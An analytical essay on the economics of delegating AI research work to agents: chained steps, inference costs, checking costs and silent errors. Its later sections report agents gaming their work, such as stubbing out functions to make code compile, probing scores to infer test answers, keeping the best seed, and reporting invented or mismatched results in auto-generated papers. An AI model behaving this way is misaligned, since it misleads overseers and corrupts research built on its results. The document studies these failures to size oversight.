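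The expected time to complete a chain of AI steps is the time to prompt the AI and check the final output, divided by the product of the success probabilities of all the steps. In one of the paper's examples, the first of three steps takes 25 units of time by hand. Checking the AI's version also takes 25, and the AI succeeds 95% of the time. The second step takes 6 units by hand or 3.5 per attempt with AI, which succeeds 30% of the time. The third takes 8 by hand or 4 per attempt with AI, which succeeds 90% of the time.

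If each step is assigned separately, the person should do the first two and the AI the third, for a total expected cost of 25 + 6 + 4/0.9 = 35.4. If the AI does all three in a chain and only the last is checked, the expected cost is 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6. The chain fails about three times out of four, but each attempt adds only the 4 units for the last check, and no person has to do or check the first step, which accounts for 25 of the 35.4 units above. The AI should therefore do the second step even though it is bad at it, because giving that step to a person would break the chain.

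The formula also shows when to add a check in the middle of a two-step chain. If the steps succeed with probabilities q1 and q2, the additional check saves human time when

cost of the middle check < cost of the final check × (1 − q1) / q2

A middle check is therefore most useful when the work before it is unreliable and the final check takes a lot of human time. Suppose the invented laboratory chains two of its four-hour tasks, and a person still needs only 0.75 hours to instruct and check the pair. A middle check would then save human time only if it took less than 0.32 hours, or about 19 minutes, including any new instructions. Without it, completing the pair takes 1.53 human hours on average, compared with 2.14 if people check each task in full. But the agents attempt 16.3 human-equivalent hours of work instead of 11.4.

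Demirer and colleagues assume that a longer chain takes no more time to check and that running the AI costs nothing. Both assumptions favor long chains. In their example, the chain would lose its advantage over the 35.4 units if checking the combined output took a little more than 9 units instead of 4. The second assumption matters more for research than for office work, because every failed chain may include a training run that the laboratory has to pay for again. They also assume that the final check is perfect. A researcher who sees only the last chart of an experiment may be unable to tell that an agent prepared the data wrongly three steps earlier, so a check right after that step would have value that the model leaves out.

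The order of the steps also matters. In another of their examples, a job has four steps, alternating between ones that suit AI and ones that don't, and the cheapest arrangement uses no AI at all. When the two suitable steps are next to each other, one check can cover both, and AI does half of the job. In the data they collected on existing workflows, AI performs consecutive steps far more often than would be expected by chance. This supports the idea that neighboring steps matter, but it does not show that companies put their checks in the right places.

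### The dispute over running costs

The running cost G has hardly counted so far because it uses no human time. But if it were rising quickly, agents could become too expensive for the tasks they have just learned to do. Ord has argued that this is happening at the frontier. He divides the cost of running a model on a task at its 50% horizon by the number of hours the task takes a human. On his reading of METR's data, this hourly cost has been rising for the best models, which would mean that time horizons have grown partly because more is spent on each hour of work.

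*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, disputes this. Redwood separates two reasons for higher bills. Models may be completing larger tasks, which would also cost more with human labor, or they may be spending more relative to what a person would cost. If one model completes one-hour tasks for $5 and its successor completes four-hour tasks for $20, the bill has quadrupled, but each human-equivalent hour still costs $5. Agents become less competitive with people only when they cost more relative to a person doing the same work. Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 came from larger tasks at a similar fraction of human cost.

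That distinction is useful, but it does not settle the disagreement. Ord's hourly cost already divides by task length, so he and Redwood disagree about whether the cost per human-equivalent hour has in fact risen. Redwood illustrates its view with invented data. Ord's figures come from real runs, but METR gives models enough tokens for their success rate to stop improving, and some of that spending may have improved results very little.

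Epoch AI also objects, in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), that Ord's comparison includes only models that were the best available when they came out, and that prices fall afterward. In April 2025 a model needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test. By December another model needed about 5 million, at around a third of the cost. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls five- to tenfold per year, but warns that benchmarks may overstate the capability of the smaller, cheaper models.

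Ord and Epoch can both be right, because a laboratory that keeps giving its newest model the hardest tasks that model can do may pay more per hour every year, while the price of last year's tasks falls sharply. For AI research the frontier price matters more, since laboratories want to use their best models, but they also have plenty of routine work that older models can do.

Ord's hourly figure is the cost of an attempt, and it doesn't reflect the later fall in prices. At the 50% horizon, an agent needs two attempts per success on average, so a completed task costs twice as much as an attempt. Redwood compares the cost of running a model with the cost of a person doing the task alone. Neither Ord's figure nor Redwood's comparison includes the cost of the people who instruct the agents and check their work, or of the computing power for experiments.

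In the invented laboratory, human time is likely to make up most of the first two costs. If a researcher's hour costs $150, instructions and checking cost about $113 per attempt. Running the agent would have to cost the same amount per attempt to equal the cost of the human time. Doing the task by hand would become cheaper only if running the agent cost more than about $308 per attempt.

Experiments can cost more than both. METR (2026) had agents try to speed up the training of a small language model in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, and counted all their spending. Experiments made up around 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. If the share is 80%, halving the price of tokens lowers the total by at most 10%. METR thinks its set-up was inefficient, since the agents had constant access to expensive hardware and ran many experiments. A person would need experiments too, so only the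 experiments that agents waste or add are an extra cost of using agents.

METR compared the agents with people at equal total spending, using a rough estimate that human contributors achieve a 1% improvement for every $2,500 of labor. The agents did better only on small budgets, and people became the better investment somewhere between $0 and $3,000, depending on the model. The agents had spent more than $10,000 by the end.

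## What it costs to check different kinds of research work

The invented laboratory's researchers spend half an hour checking every four-hour task, but in real research the checking time depends on the kind of work. A person can confirm within minutes that a program runs faster and still gives the same outputs, but it may take weeks to find out whether a change to training helps a large model.

### Two ratios

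A result can be expensive to check compared with what it cost to produce, or compared with what a person would have needed to do the work:

cost ratio = checking cost / generation cost

checking share = human checking time / time a person would need for the task

At $150 per hour, half an hour of checking costs the laboratory $75. If running the agent costs $15 per attempt, the cost ratio is 5. If the price of running agents falls tenfold, the cost ratio rises to 50, even though people check the same way as before. The checking share is 0.5 / 4, or 12.5%, at either price.

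If the cost ratio is high, cheaper agents would save the laboratory very little. The checking share determines whether the laboratory should use agents at all, because the time spent on instruction and checking, as a fraction of the time a person would need to do the task, must be less than the agent's probability of success.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model the difference between the cost of automating a task and the cost of verifying it. They assume that computing power and accumulated knowledge push the cost of automation down exponentially, while human time and experience limit how far the cost of verification can fall. They use this difference to explain why chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds, were the first widely adopted uses of AI. The model is theoretical and doesn't measure either cost. Its limit on verification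 is also less convincing where a program can do most of the checking. Cheaper generation alone doesn't change the checking share, but better tests or clearer reports can lower it, and longer or more convoluted output can raise it.

### Reading, reruns and waiting

Checking takes human reading time and computation for reruns, and it delays the work. For software, *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) also counts security analysis, rework and the failures that checks miss.

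Reading takes a long time because the reader has to reconstruct what whoever did the work would already know, such as why a step is there and what else was tried. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of about 200 developers, 69% agreed that reviewing code line by line could not keep up with agents. To check the output, 63% compared it with the requirements, 56% read the changes, and only 38% relied on automated tests.

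Code review took a lot of developers' time even without agents. According to *The End of Code Review* (2026), developers at large organizations spend 10–15% of their working hours on it. The paper argues that AI reviewers have made human inspection unnecessary, but that depends on how reliable those reviewers are. *Beyond Code Generation* cites a figure from Google of about 60 minutes that a code author spends actively working on a change between sending it for review and submitting it. Code written by AI seems to need slightly more discussion. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of comments on it than on code written by people.

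People who never used the agent also do some of the reading. Of 299 respondents in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), 55% had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, and they spent an average of 1.6 hours a week on it. A laboratory that asks researchers only about their own agents would miss these hours.

Reruns matter most when an experiment reports a small gain. Suppose an agent trains one model with a new method and one with the old, and the new one scores higher by d. Training the same model again from different random starting values gives scores that vary with standard deviation σ. With n runs of each method, the standard error of the difference is σ × √(2/n). For the gain to be at least two standard errors, a common but rather lenient threshold, the laboratory needs

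n ≥ 8 × (σ / d)²

Checking a gain twice as large as the noise takes two runs of each method. A gain equal to the noise takes eight runs of each, and a gain half as large as the noise takes 32. That last check uses 64 runs in total, for a result that the agent produced with two. Even then, a real gain of exactly that size would miss the threshold about half the time. The reading takes equally long in each case, so checking a small improvement can take little human time but a great deal of computation.

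A delay in checking a result is harmless if nobody needs the result yet. But suppose the check takes three days, and agents meanwhile make ten attempts a day at follow-up tasks that depend on the result. If the result has a 30% chance of being wrong, the laboratory can expect to lose nine of those 30 attempts, along with the 6.75 hours its researchers spend on instruction and checking for those nine. Waiting for the check would avoid that loss but postpone all 30 attempts by three days.

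### Work that comes with its own test

Making a program faster is among the easiest kinds of research work to check. An adequate check involves running the old and new versions on the same inputs, including some the agent has not seen, comparing the outputs, and timing both versions several times on the same machine. Someone should then read enough of the code to confirm it computes its answers rather than looking up stored ones.

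Porting means rewriting a program in another language or for other hardware while keeping its behavior. It can be almost as easy to check if the original program has good tests. The new version has to pass all of them on every system it is meant for, with none removed or skipped. Tests never cover everything, so people should also read samples of the code and try the program in real use.

A port of Bun, a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, shows how far a good test suite can reduce the checking share. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. Up to 64 instances of Claude worked at once, at a cost of about $165,000. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns it, so he is not a neutral source.

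Bun's tests were written in a third language, so the agents could run them unchanged on the new version. The tests contained over a million assertions, which are conditions the program has to satisfy. Other Claude instances reviewed each change before the tests ran. Sumner monitored the work on most days, read many passages of the old and new code side by side, and confirmed that the tests were running before he merged the port.

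He estimates that the port would have taken three engineers a year, or about 6,000 hours. Even if he worked 16 hours on each of the 11 days, his total of 176 hours would be about 3% of that. Those hours include writing instructions and repairing the process as well as checking. At $150 an hour, they would cost $26,400, compared with the $165,000 spent on the agents. The cost ratio is therefore below 1, although the agents' bill also covers their reviews of one another's work.

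His estimate of a year is uncertain. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a rewrite planned for nine months can easily take 18, because the original program keeps gaining features. But Sumner says the team would never have done the port by hand, so it was probably worth less to them than 6,000 hours of their work.

The 3% doesn't include the years of work that went into the tests, the work that came after the merge, such as 11 rounds of AI security review, or the repairs to 19 known regressions (things that worked in the old version and broke in the new one). Many of the regressions came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, an assertion contained a command that updated a list of files. Zig runs such a command in every version of the program, but Rust drops it from the version that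 users get, so a feature broke for users but still worked for developers.

A weaker check would have let much worse errors through. When Sumner asked the agents to make every part of the program compile, they replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins, so the code compiled but didn't do its job.

### When passing the tests is not enough

Most software has fewer tests than Bun, and people expect more from new code than from a port. METR has twice compared test results with human judgments of whether a project could use an agent's work.

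In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the projects' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR staff reviewed 15 of the agent's pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) and found none of them ready to merge. The four that had passed the tests needed an estimated 26 minutes of repair on average, about a third of the 1.3 hours people had taken to do the tasks. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The sample of four is very small, and METR describes its repair estimates as rough and subjective.

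The second comparison was larger and used the projects' own maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. In March 2026, METR (2026) had four maintainers from three projects review 296 AI-generated pull requests without telling them whether AI or a person wrote each change. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses automated tests to score solutions to real software problems.

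The maintainers also reviewed 47 human changes their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. After adjusting for this inconsistency, METR found that the share of AI solutions maintainers would merge was about 24 percentage points below the share that passed the tests. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the solutions that passed. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimated 50% horizon fell from about 50 minutes under automatic scoring to about 8 minutes under the maintainers' judgment.

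METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of acceptable work. They had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a change after review. Some rejections concerned style, which matters less in a throwaway experiment than in software that thousands of people use. The models are also at least a year old. The maintainers recorded how long each review took and how long they would have needed to write the change themselves. Those figures would give the checking share directly, but METR's post reports neither.

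If the invented laboratory's 70% success rate counts passed tests, and only half of the results that pass are usable, the human time per completed task with retries doubles from 1.07 hours to 0.75 / 0.35 = 2.14 hours. If researchers instead repair each result that passes, and each repair takes a third of the original four hours, the total is 2.4 hours.

Discarded work is also common in everyday use. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, found that 59.4% of the code agents produced ended up in the users' saved changes. The rest includes code that the agents themselves replaced, so not all of it failed a check.

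### How long developers spent reviewing in 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), a trial by METR, is one of the few studies that give a figure for checking time. Developers worked on tasks from projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or disallowed for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. According to details reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's outputs and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning them up.

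If the 9% refers to tasks where AI was allowed, it equals about 11% of the time the same work would have taken without AI, which is close to the invented laboratory's 12.5%. But the developers still did much of the work themselves, so the checking share must have been higher for the parts that AI wrote.

The slowdown may not hold for current tools. In a later study, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for returning developers and 4% for new participants, although both confidence intervals included no effect. METR called the data "only very weak evidence" about the size of any improvement. It thought the data probably understated the gains, because many developers refused to work without AI or withheld tasks on which they expected AI to help most.

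Some developers in the later study also had trouble recording their time because they worked on other things while an agent ran, so the share of time spent checking is harder to measure now than in 2025. In another study, METR (2026) used transcripts instead. It had a language model estimate how long people would have needed for the work in 5,305 agent transcripts from seven of its staff, and compared this with the time they actually spent. The time savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x, which METR considers a soft upper limit on the real gain. Asking people directly is not much better. METR (2026) pointed out in a survey report that participants in the 2025 trial had overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average.

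### Experiments and what they mean

An agent's reproduction of a published paper takes fairly little effort to check because the researcher can compare its numbers with those in the paper. The researcher also has to make sure that the agent got its numbers by running the experiment, and did not copy them or adjust the method until they matched.

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes a similar task, rebuilding the web interface for an economic model from the paper and the original website. The author thought it would take a person several days. An agent produced a working site, but many of its predictions differed greatly from those of the original. He spent 30 to 60 minutes getting AI to attempt the task and analyzing the result, a few percent of the time a person would need. One clearly wrong prediction was enough to reject the site. Accepting a good reproduction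 would have taken longer, because it requires comparing results across many settings of a model with more than 40 parameters. Estimates of the share of task time needed for checking can therefore be too low for successful attempts if they are based on failed ones.

An experiment that a researcher has fully specified, such as the earlier test of a training schedule, has no published answer to compare the result with. The researcher has to check the code, check that the comparison is fair, and repeat the runs enough times to rule out luck. If the gain is about as large as the noise, the repeated runs would use eight times as much computing power as the agent's original experiment.

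A surprising result takes more work to check because a correct measurement can still have the wrong explanation. If a model suddenly does better on mathematics after a change to its training data, it may have learned to reason better, seen some of the test questions during training, or merely started formatting its answers in a way the scoring program accepts. To check the agent's explanation, someone has to design an experiment that distinguishes it from each serious alternative, which can take as much work as finding the result did.

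An Epoch AI author had a small version of this problem when he asked a model to write an article about a forecasting survey. The draft included an explanation of why forecasters had underestimated progress on a cybersecurity test, but he could find no justification for any of its claims. After he gave the model about forty comments over two rounds, many errors remained, and he would have preferred to rewrite the article from scratch. In such a case, the laboratory has to do the checking and then the whole task as well.

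### One result, three checks

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic gave agents a research task with an automatic score, but the score measured only part of what the researchers wanted to know. The task was weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. This problem is a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score, "performance gap recovered", is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels.

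Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, 800 agent-hours in total, and reached 0.97. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour according to Anthropic. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, since they used far more working time and could submit unlimited solutions for scoring.

Scoring a solution took no human effort, but the agents found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. Some tried many random starting values and kept the best. Others worked out the test's correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and seeing how the score changed. In a version of the task about judging computer programs, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. The researchers had tried to make the task resistant to such tricks but predicted none of these.

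Anthropic therefore also tested two of the methods on different kinds of data. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, according to Anthropic's results as quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026). The coding score was still double the human baseline. The other method worked on mathematics but failed on coding. This check required additional training runs but still took little compute, because the models were small and each run took less than two hours.

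The most expensive check was testing whether a method would help in practice. Wen and colleagues applied a method that had scored 0.78 to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The improvement was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they adapted the method poorly, since they tried only one way of getting the model to state its preferences. The check therefore did not settle whether the method works on large models.

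Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' ideas than they would have spent coming up with them. This suggests a checking share well below 100%, although they don't report the hours. They expect ideas to become harder to verify if agents optimize only for the score.

Their statement also leaves out the work of building the task and its scoring system, which is spread over every result the system scores. If building them takes 200 hours, that adds 12 minutes per attempt when the system scores 1,000 attempts, but 20 hours per attempt when it scores only ten. Automatic scoring therefore takes much less work per result for problems that need many attempts than for questions a laboratory asks once.

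### Evaluations, large training runs and concepts

Designing an evaluation is a kind of research, and no existing score shows whether the design is good. An adequate check starts with people solving some of the tasks and reading a sample of the answers marked wrong, in case the scoring is at fault. OpenAI notes that tests taken from pull requests may reject correct solutions because they were written for one particular change. The designers should then run the evaluation on models whose relative abilities they already know, and let capable agents try to cheat. Wen and colleagues' experience suggests that inspecting the task in advance will not reveal every way to cheat.

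Changes to pretraining, the long first stage of training on large amounts of text, can be quick to read but the most expensive to check, because some of them help small models and stop helping as models grow. Laboratories can test a change at several sizes and extrapolate, but an adequate check still requires a final run close to full size. If the agent's trial cost $1,000 and the final run needs 1,000 times as much computing power, the check costs $1 million and may take weeks, even if a person spends little time on it.

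Small trials can also reject good ideas. Wen and colleagues found that some directions mostly failed on their small models, which lacked the necessary abilities, but might work on more capable ones. A laboratory that does large runs only when small ones succeed would never find out whether those directions work on more capable models.

Experiments often can't settle conceptual work, such as a new definition of deception in AI systems or an argument about why a training method should generalize. To check it, a reader has to reconstruct the argument, search for counterexamples and consider whether the concept covers the cases it should. If the work is a formal proof, a program may be able to check the derivation, but a person still has to judge whether the assumptions fit the question. For other conceptual work, readers may become confident only after other researchers have tried to use the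 idea.

The table gives rough values for the eight kinds of work. All are estimates except the 3% for porting, which comes from the calculation for Bun and includes Sumner's other work on the port. Computation is relative to what the agent used to produce the result.

| Kind of work | Adequate check | Checking share | Computation for the check | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up code against fixed tests | Same outputs on new inputs, repeated timing | 1–5% | Less than 1x | Minutes to hours |
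| Porting software | Full independent tests, samples of code, trial use | 3% for Bun; up to 10% elsewhere | Less than 1x | Days to weeks |
| Reproducing a paper | Comparison with published results, proof that the runs took place | 5–15% | Up to 1x | Hours to days |
| Running a specified experiment | Code against specification, repeated runs | 10–25% | 2x to 30x | Days |
| Interpreting a surprising result | Experiments that separate rival explanations | 30–100% | 1x to 10x | Days to weeks |
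| Designing an evaluation | Solving tasks by hand, known models, attempts to cheat | 30–100% | 1x to 10x | Weeks |
| Pretraining change that shows only at large scale | Trials at several sizes, then a run near full size | 5–20% | 100x to 1,000x | Weeks to months |
| Conceptual work | Reconstruction, counterexamples, use by others | 20% to over 100% | Usually little | No fixed end |

The invented laboratory saves human time on a four-hour task if the checking share is below 64%, assuming a success probability of 0.7 and 15 minutes of instruction. With a success probability of 0.4, the limit falls to 34%. It would be 23% if OpenAI's 29% success rate for building training and evaluation environments applied to four-hour tasks. In that case, going by the estimates in the table, researchers would save time by designing their evaluations themselves.

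## Undetected errors and false research conclusions

When an error gets past a researcher's check, other people and agents build on a wrong result. Errors in machine-learning experiments are especially easy to miss, because a program with a serious bug will often still train a model and report a believable score.

### Code that runs but is wrong

Training adjusts a model toward whatever target the code provides, so even a partly broken model usually improves. Nobody knows beforehand what score correct code would produce, so a researcher who hoped for 71% and gets 69% will probably blame the idea rather than the code.

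*LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) distinguishes silent bugs from bugs that crash the program. No general test can find silent bugs, because the correct output depends on what each piece of code is supposed to do. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) points out that AI-written code can also run successfully while implementing the wrong algorithm.

People wrote silent bugs long before agents did. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021) examined 1,168 reported issues and found 77 reproducible silent bugs in TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library. *TTrace* (2025) reproduced 11 in two libraries for training large models and found three more, which NVIDIA confirmed. Those libraries have many users who can notice problems, but nobody else uses the code that an agent wrote overnight for a single experiment.

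Different bugs lead to different false conclusions. Suppose, for example, that an agent has 10,000 labeled examples, many of them near-copies of one another, and splits them at random into training and test data. Copies of many test examples end up in the training data, an error called data leakage, so a model can score well by memorizing them. The researcher then concludes that the method works on new examples. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) collected 20 papers documenting errors in 17 fields that use machine learning. All 20 reported leakage, and the errors they documented affected 329 papers.

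When a researcher tries more settings for a new method than for the baseline, as in the earlier training schedule example, they credit the method with a gain that came from the extra tuning.

A faulty attention mask can make a new model design look worse or better than it is. Language models process texts in batches and pad the shorter ones with filler, which a mask excludes from the calculation. If the code ignores this mask, the filler can lower the model's scores, and the researcher may reject a good design. Another mask hides the words the model has to predict. If it is off by one position, the model can copy the next word instead of predicting it, and the researcher concludes that the new design is far better at modeling language.

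Mistakes in the learning-rate schedule, which usually makes training updates smaller toward the end, tend to hide good ideas. If an agent tests a new method with a schedule set for 10,000 steps but stops at 5,000 to save computing power, the model misses the small final updates that usually improve it. The new method then looks worse than it is when compared with an older one that completed its schedule.

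An evaluation script may also load the wrong part of the data. If it scores models on their training examples, a larger model might get 98% and a smaller one 90% only because the larger one memorized more. The researcher would then conclude that the larger model generalizes better.

Finally, an agent may run an experiment with several random seeds, which determine things like the model's starting values, and report only the best run. If a useless change has a 5% chance of looking like a gain with one seed, it has a 14% chance (1 − 0.95³) with the best of three.

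Programs can find some of these bugs. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) describes a tool that runs 18 checks on a model in about a second. On 191 models from families not used in its development, it detected 78% of deliberately inserted bugs, while a tool that monitors training detected 48%. It also found published models that ignore their attention masks. But it could address only 3 of 28 real bugs from a programmers' forum and 3 of 18 real training errors from another collection. Most of the real bugs were outside the model's code, where wrong data splits, unequal tuning and selected seeds also occur.

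### Audits of AI-generated research

Several groups have audited systems that run whole research projects and write papers about them. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, gave two such systems an invented classification task with 20% or 30% of the test labels deliberately wrong, so a correct experiment could not score much above 80% or 70%, respectively. One of them, The AI Scientist v2, reported 100% in three of its 20 runs and 97% in another. In those runs it had used a subset of the data or made up its own, rather than looking at the test answers, and its papers sometimes did not disclose this.

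Luo and Shah's team also tested how the systems choose which result to report. When the training, validation and test scores of five candidate experiments agreed, The AI Scientist v2 never chose the worst. When the researchers reversed only the test scores, it chose the candidate with the worst training and validation scores 49% of the time. Choosing a result by its test score inflates the reported score, even if every run was correct.

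*ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) reran the code behind papers from five systems. For two of the systems, the reported score matched the rerun in only 5 of 12 papers. In one paper, the submitted solution scored 22.79, but the text reported 25.39, which was another variant's score. A different system wrote its code and its papers in separate stages, and 12 of its 15 papers described a fundamentally different algorithm from the one in the code. Some mismatches had more innocent causes, such as missing files or random variation. All five systems used the same model, so the large differences between them came mainly from how they organized the work. Meng and colleagues' own system had the best results.

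The differences between agents can be just as large. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 117 papers written by three coding agents with the underlying files. The reported results did not match the files in 5% of Codex's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 77% of Kimi Code's. Codex's main weakness was experiments too small to support a conclusion. An automated reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as human conference submissions, so these faults are hard to see without the code and logs.

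Other audits found similar problems. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a study by Beel and colleagues in which 5 of 12 experiments failed and 4 of the 7 resulting manuscripts had incorrect or invented numbers. In *MLReplicate* (2026), human reviewers found fabricated or unsupported experimental content from all four systems they evaluated. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026), Wang, Li and colleagues report that 3.6–16.7% of their own system's audited claims either did not match the sources, code or experiments or could not be verified against them.

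The audits show that a finished experiment with plausible numbers can easily be wrong. None of these figures is an error rate for the invented laboratory, because a full paper offers many more opportunities for error than a four-hour task, and some of the systems ran on models that are now old.

### Working code, wrong conclusions

An agent can also reach a wrong conclusion from correct numbers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Each question was given to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for running the model, and computing power for experiments. The agents fixed problems with their machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers with very little human help. The original authors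 reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The lower-scoring paper was about detecting, without the correct answers, when changes in the data have made a model for tabular data less accurate. The agent tested a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no internal signal would. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, agreed from his own experience that those signals don't work, but called the general conclusion a "proof by example" fallacy.

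The detector that the agent recommended instead was essentially an existing method, and the paper's main text and appendix gave different descriptions of it. It beat two published detectors on artificially changed data, but its score fell from 0.76 to 0.60 on real changes, where guessing would score 0.5. The agent had also written its own version of one competing detector, although the original code was public, so a poor copy might explain part of the recommended detector's advantage.

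The other paper tested whether changing a language model's weights can control its personality traits. The agent picked five traits without a principled reason, and its results did not hold when it expanded the set to ten. It trained the model on texts typical of a trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting words from a list, so a model that had learned only the vocabulary would have scored well.

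The agent used few training texts and did not justify their number or coverage. The reviewer thought this was largely why the agent failed to produce the harmful behavior it set out to study. In a fair comparison, changing the weights also worked no better than an existing method, so the paper gave little reason to use the new method.

Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to get a better result. Subagents misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case. The most serious problems were in the agents' choice of experiments and the conclusions they drew from them, so checking whether the numbers matched the code would probably have missed these problems.

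The agents may also have discarded good ideas. Their first hypotheses resembled those in the original research, but the agents dropped them after small, weak tests. The agent studying personality traits planned about 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left. We don't know whether better tests would have supported any of the rejected ideas.

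Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written both. Some of the team's leaders are also known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which may have influenced the design. However, when the team repeated the tabular experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent again ran weak tests and contributed nothing new, although it found data with real changes. This kind of checking also takes a lot of time. The team spent over a hundred hours analyzing the agents' logs, according to its summary, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*.

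### How many reported gains are real

Even a low error rate can make many reported gains false if most ideas don't work. Let b be the share of ideas that work, s the chance that a test detects one that works, and f the chance that a test reports a gain for one that doesn't:

share of reported gains that are real = b × s / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose a laboratory tests 100 ideas, of which 10 work, and its tests detect 80% of those. With a false-positive rate of 5%, it reports 8 real gains and 4.5 false ones on average, so 64% of the reported gains are real. If bugs raise the false-positive rate to 15%, false gains rise to 13.5, and only 37% of the reported gains are real.

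Bugs in a minority of experiments could triple the false-positive rate. Suppose a useless idea looks like a gain in 5% of experiments without a bug and 55% of those with a silent bug. If one experiment in five has a silent bug, the overall false-positive rate would be 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 55% = 15%.

Bugs can also make tests miss real gains. The table includes one case in which bugs reduce the detection rate to 50%, and another in which the tests are good but only two of the 100 ideas work.

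| Ideas that work | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Real gains reported | False gains reported | Share real | Good ideas missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 5% | 8 | 4.5 | 64% | 2 |
| 10 | 80% | 15% | 8 | 13.5 | 37% | 2 |
| 10 | 50% | 15% | 5 | 13.5 | 27% | 5 |
| 2 | 80% | 5% | 1.6 | 4.9 | 25% | 0.4 |

### The cost of believing a wrong result

The later damage from a false conclusion is roughly

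damage = experiments that build on it before discovery × cost of each

If each of these experiments has a 10% chance of exposing the error, the laboratory will run an average of ten to find it. Each attempt in the invented laboratory takes 0.75 hours of human time, so the ten experiments waste 7.5 hours. A visible failure wastes only the 0.75 hours spent on the failed attempt. A silent error wastes 8.25 hours including the original attempt, or 11 times as much, not counting wasted computing power or the work of finding out which other results depended on it.

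Running agents in parallel can increase the work lost to an undetected error. If a laboratory starts 100 follow-up attempts overnight, all 100 may be wasted, along with 75 human hours, even if the first would have been enough to expose the error.

A false gain does much more damage when it leads to a large training run. Suppose a laboratory tests every reported gain in a $1 million trial near full size. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it pays for 12.5 trials to confirm 8 real gains, or about $1.6 million per real gain. At 15%, it pays for 21.5 trials to confirm the same 8, or $2.7 million per real gain.

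False negatives are harder to discover, because people rarely build on an idea that seems to have failed. In the first row of the table, the laboratory rejects 87.5 ideas, of which only two work. If it retested all of them with the same 80% detection rate, it would need about 55 tests for each good idea it recovered, compared with 12.5 tests for each good idea it finds among new ones. The laboratory is therefore sensible to leave the rejected ideas alone, so a good idea rejected because of a bug will probably never be recovered. If that idea would have cut training costs by 2% at a laboratory that spends $10 million a month on training, each month without it costs $200,000.

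### How much checking is worth buying

An additional check is worth buying if

cost of the check < chance the result is wrong × chance the check finds the error × damage avoided

With a false-positive rate of 5%, a reported gain has a 36% chance of being false. If a check finds 80% of errors and each would cause 7.5 hours of damage, the check is worth up to 0.36 × 0.8 × 7.5 = 2.2 hours. With a false-positive rate of 15%, the check is worth up to 3.8 hours. If the check sometimes rejects correct results, the value of the good ideas lost must be subtracted from these figures.

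Most checks find the easy errors first, so each further hour of checking gains less. Suppose every hour halves the chance that an error remains. If e is the initial chance of an error and D the damage in hours, then h hours of checking lead to a total expected cost of

h + e × D × 2^(−h)

The time spent on checking plus the expected time lost to undetected errors is lowest when h = log₂(0.69 × e × D). With e = 0.36, the best amount of additional checking is about 0.9 hours for a result on which ten later attempts depend, 4.2 hours for one that supports 100, and 7.5 hours for one that supports 1,000. Each tenfold increase in the damage adds 3.3 hours. Below about five dependent attempts, further checking takes more time than it saves.

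The halving is an assumption, but the calculation shows why spending a fixed half hour checking each result is a poor policy. A laboratory should spend little time checking a result that nobody will use and much more on one that many agents are about to build on.

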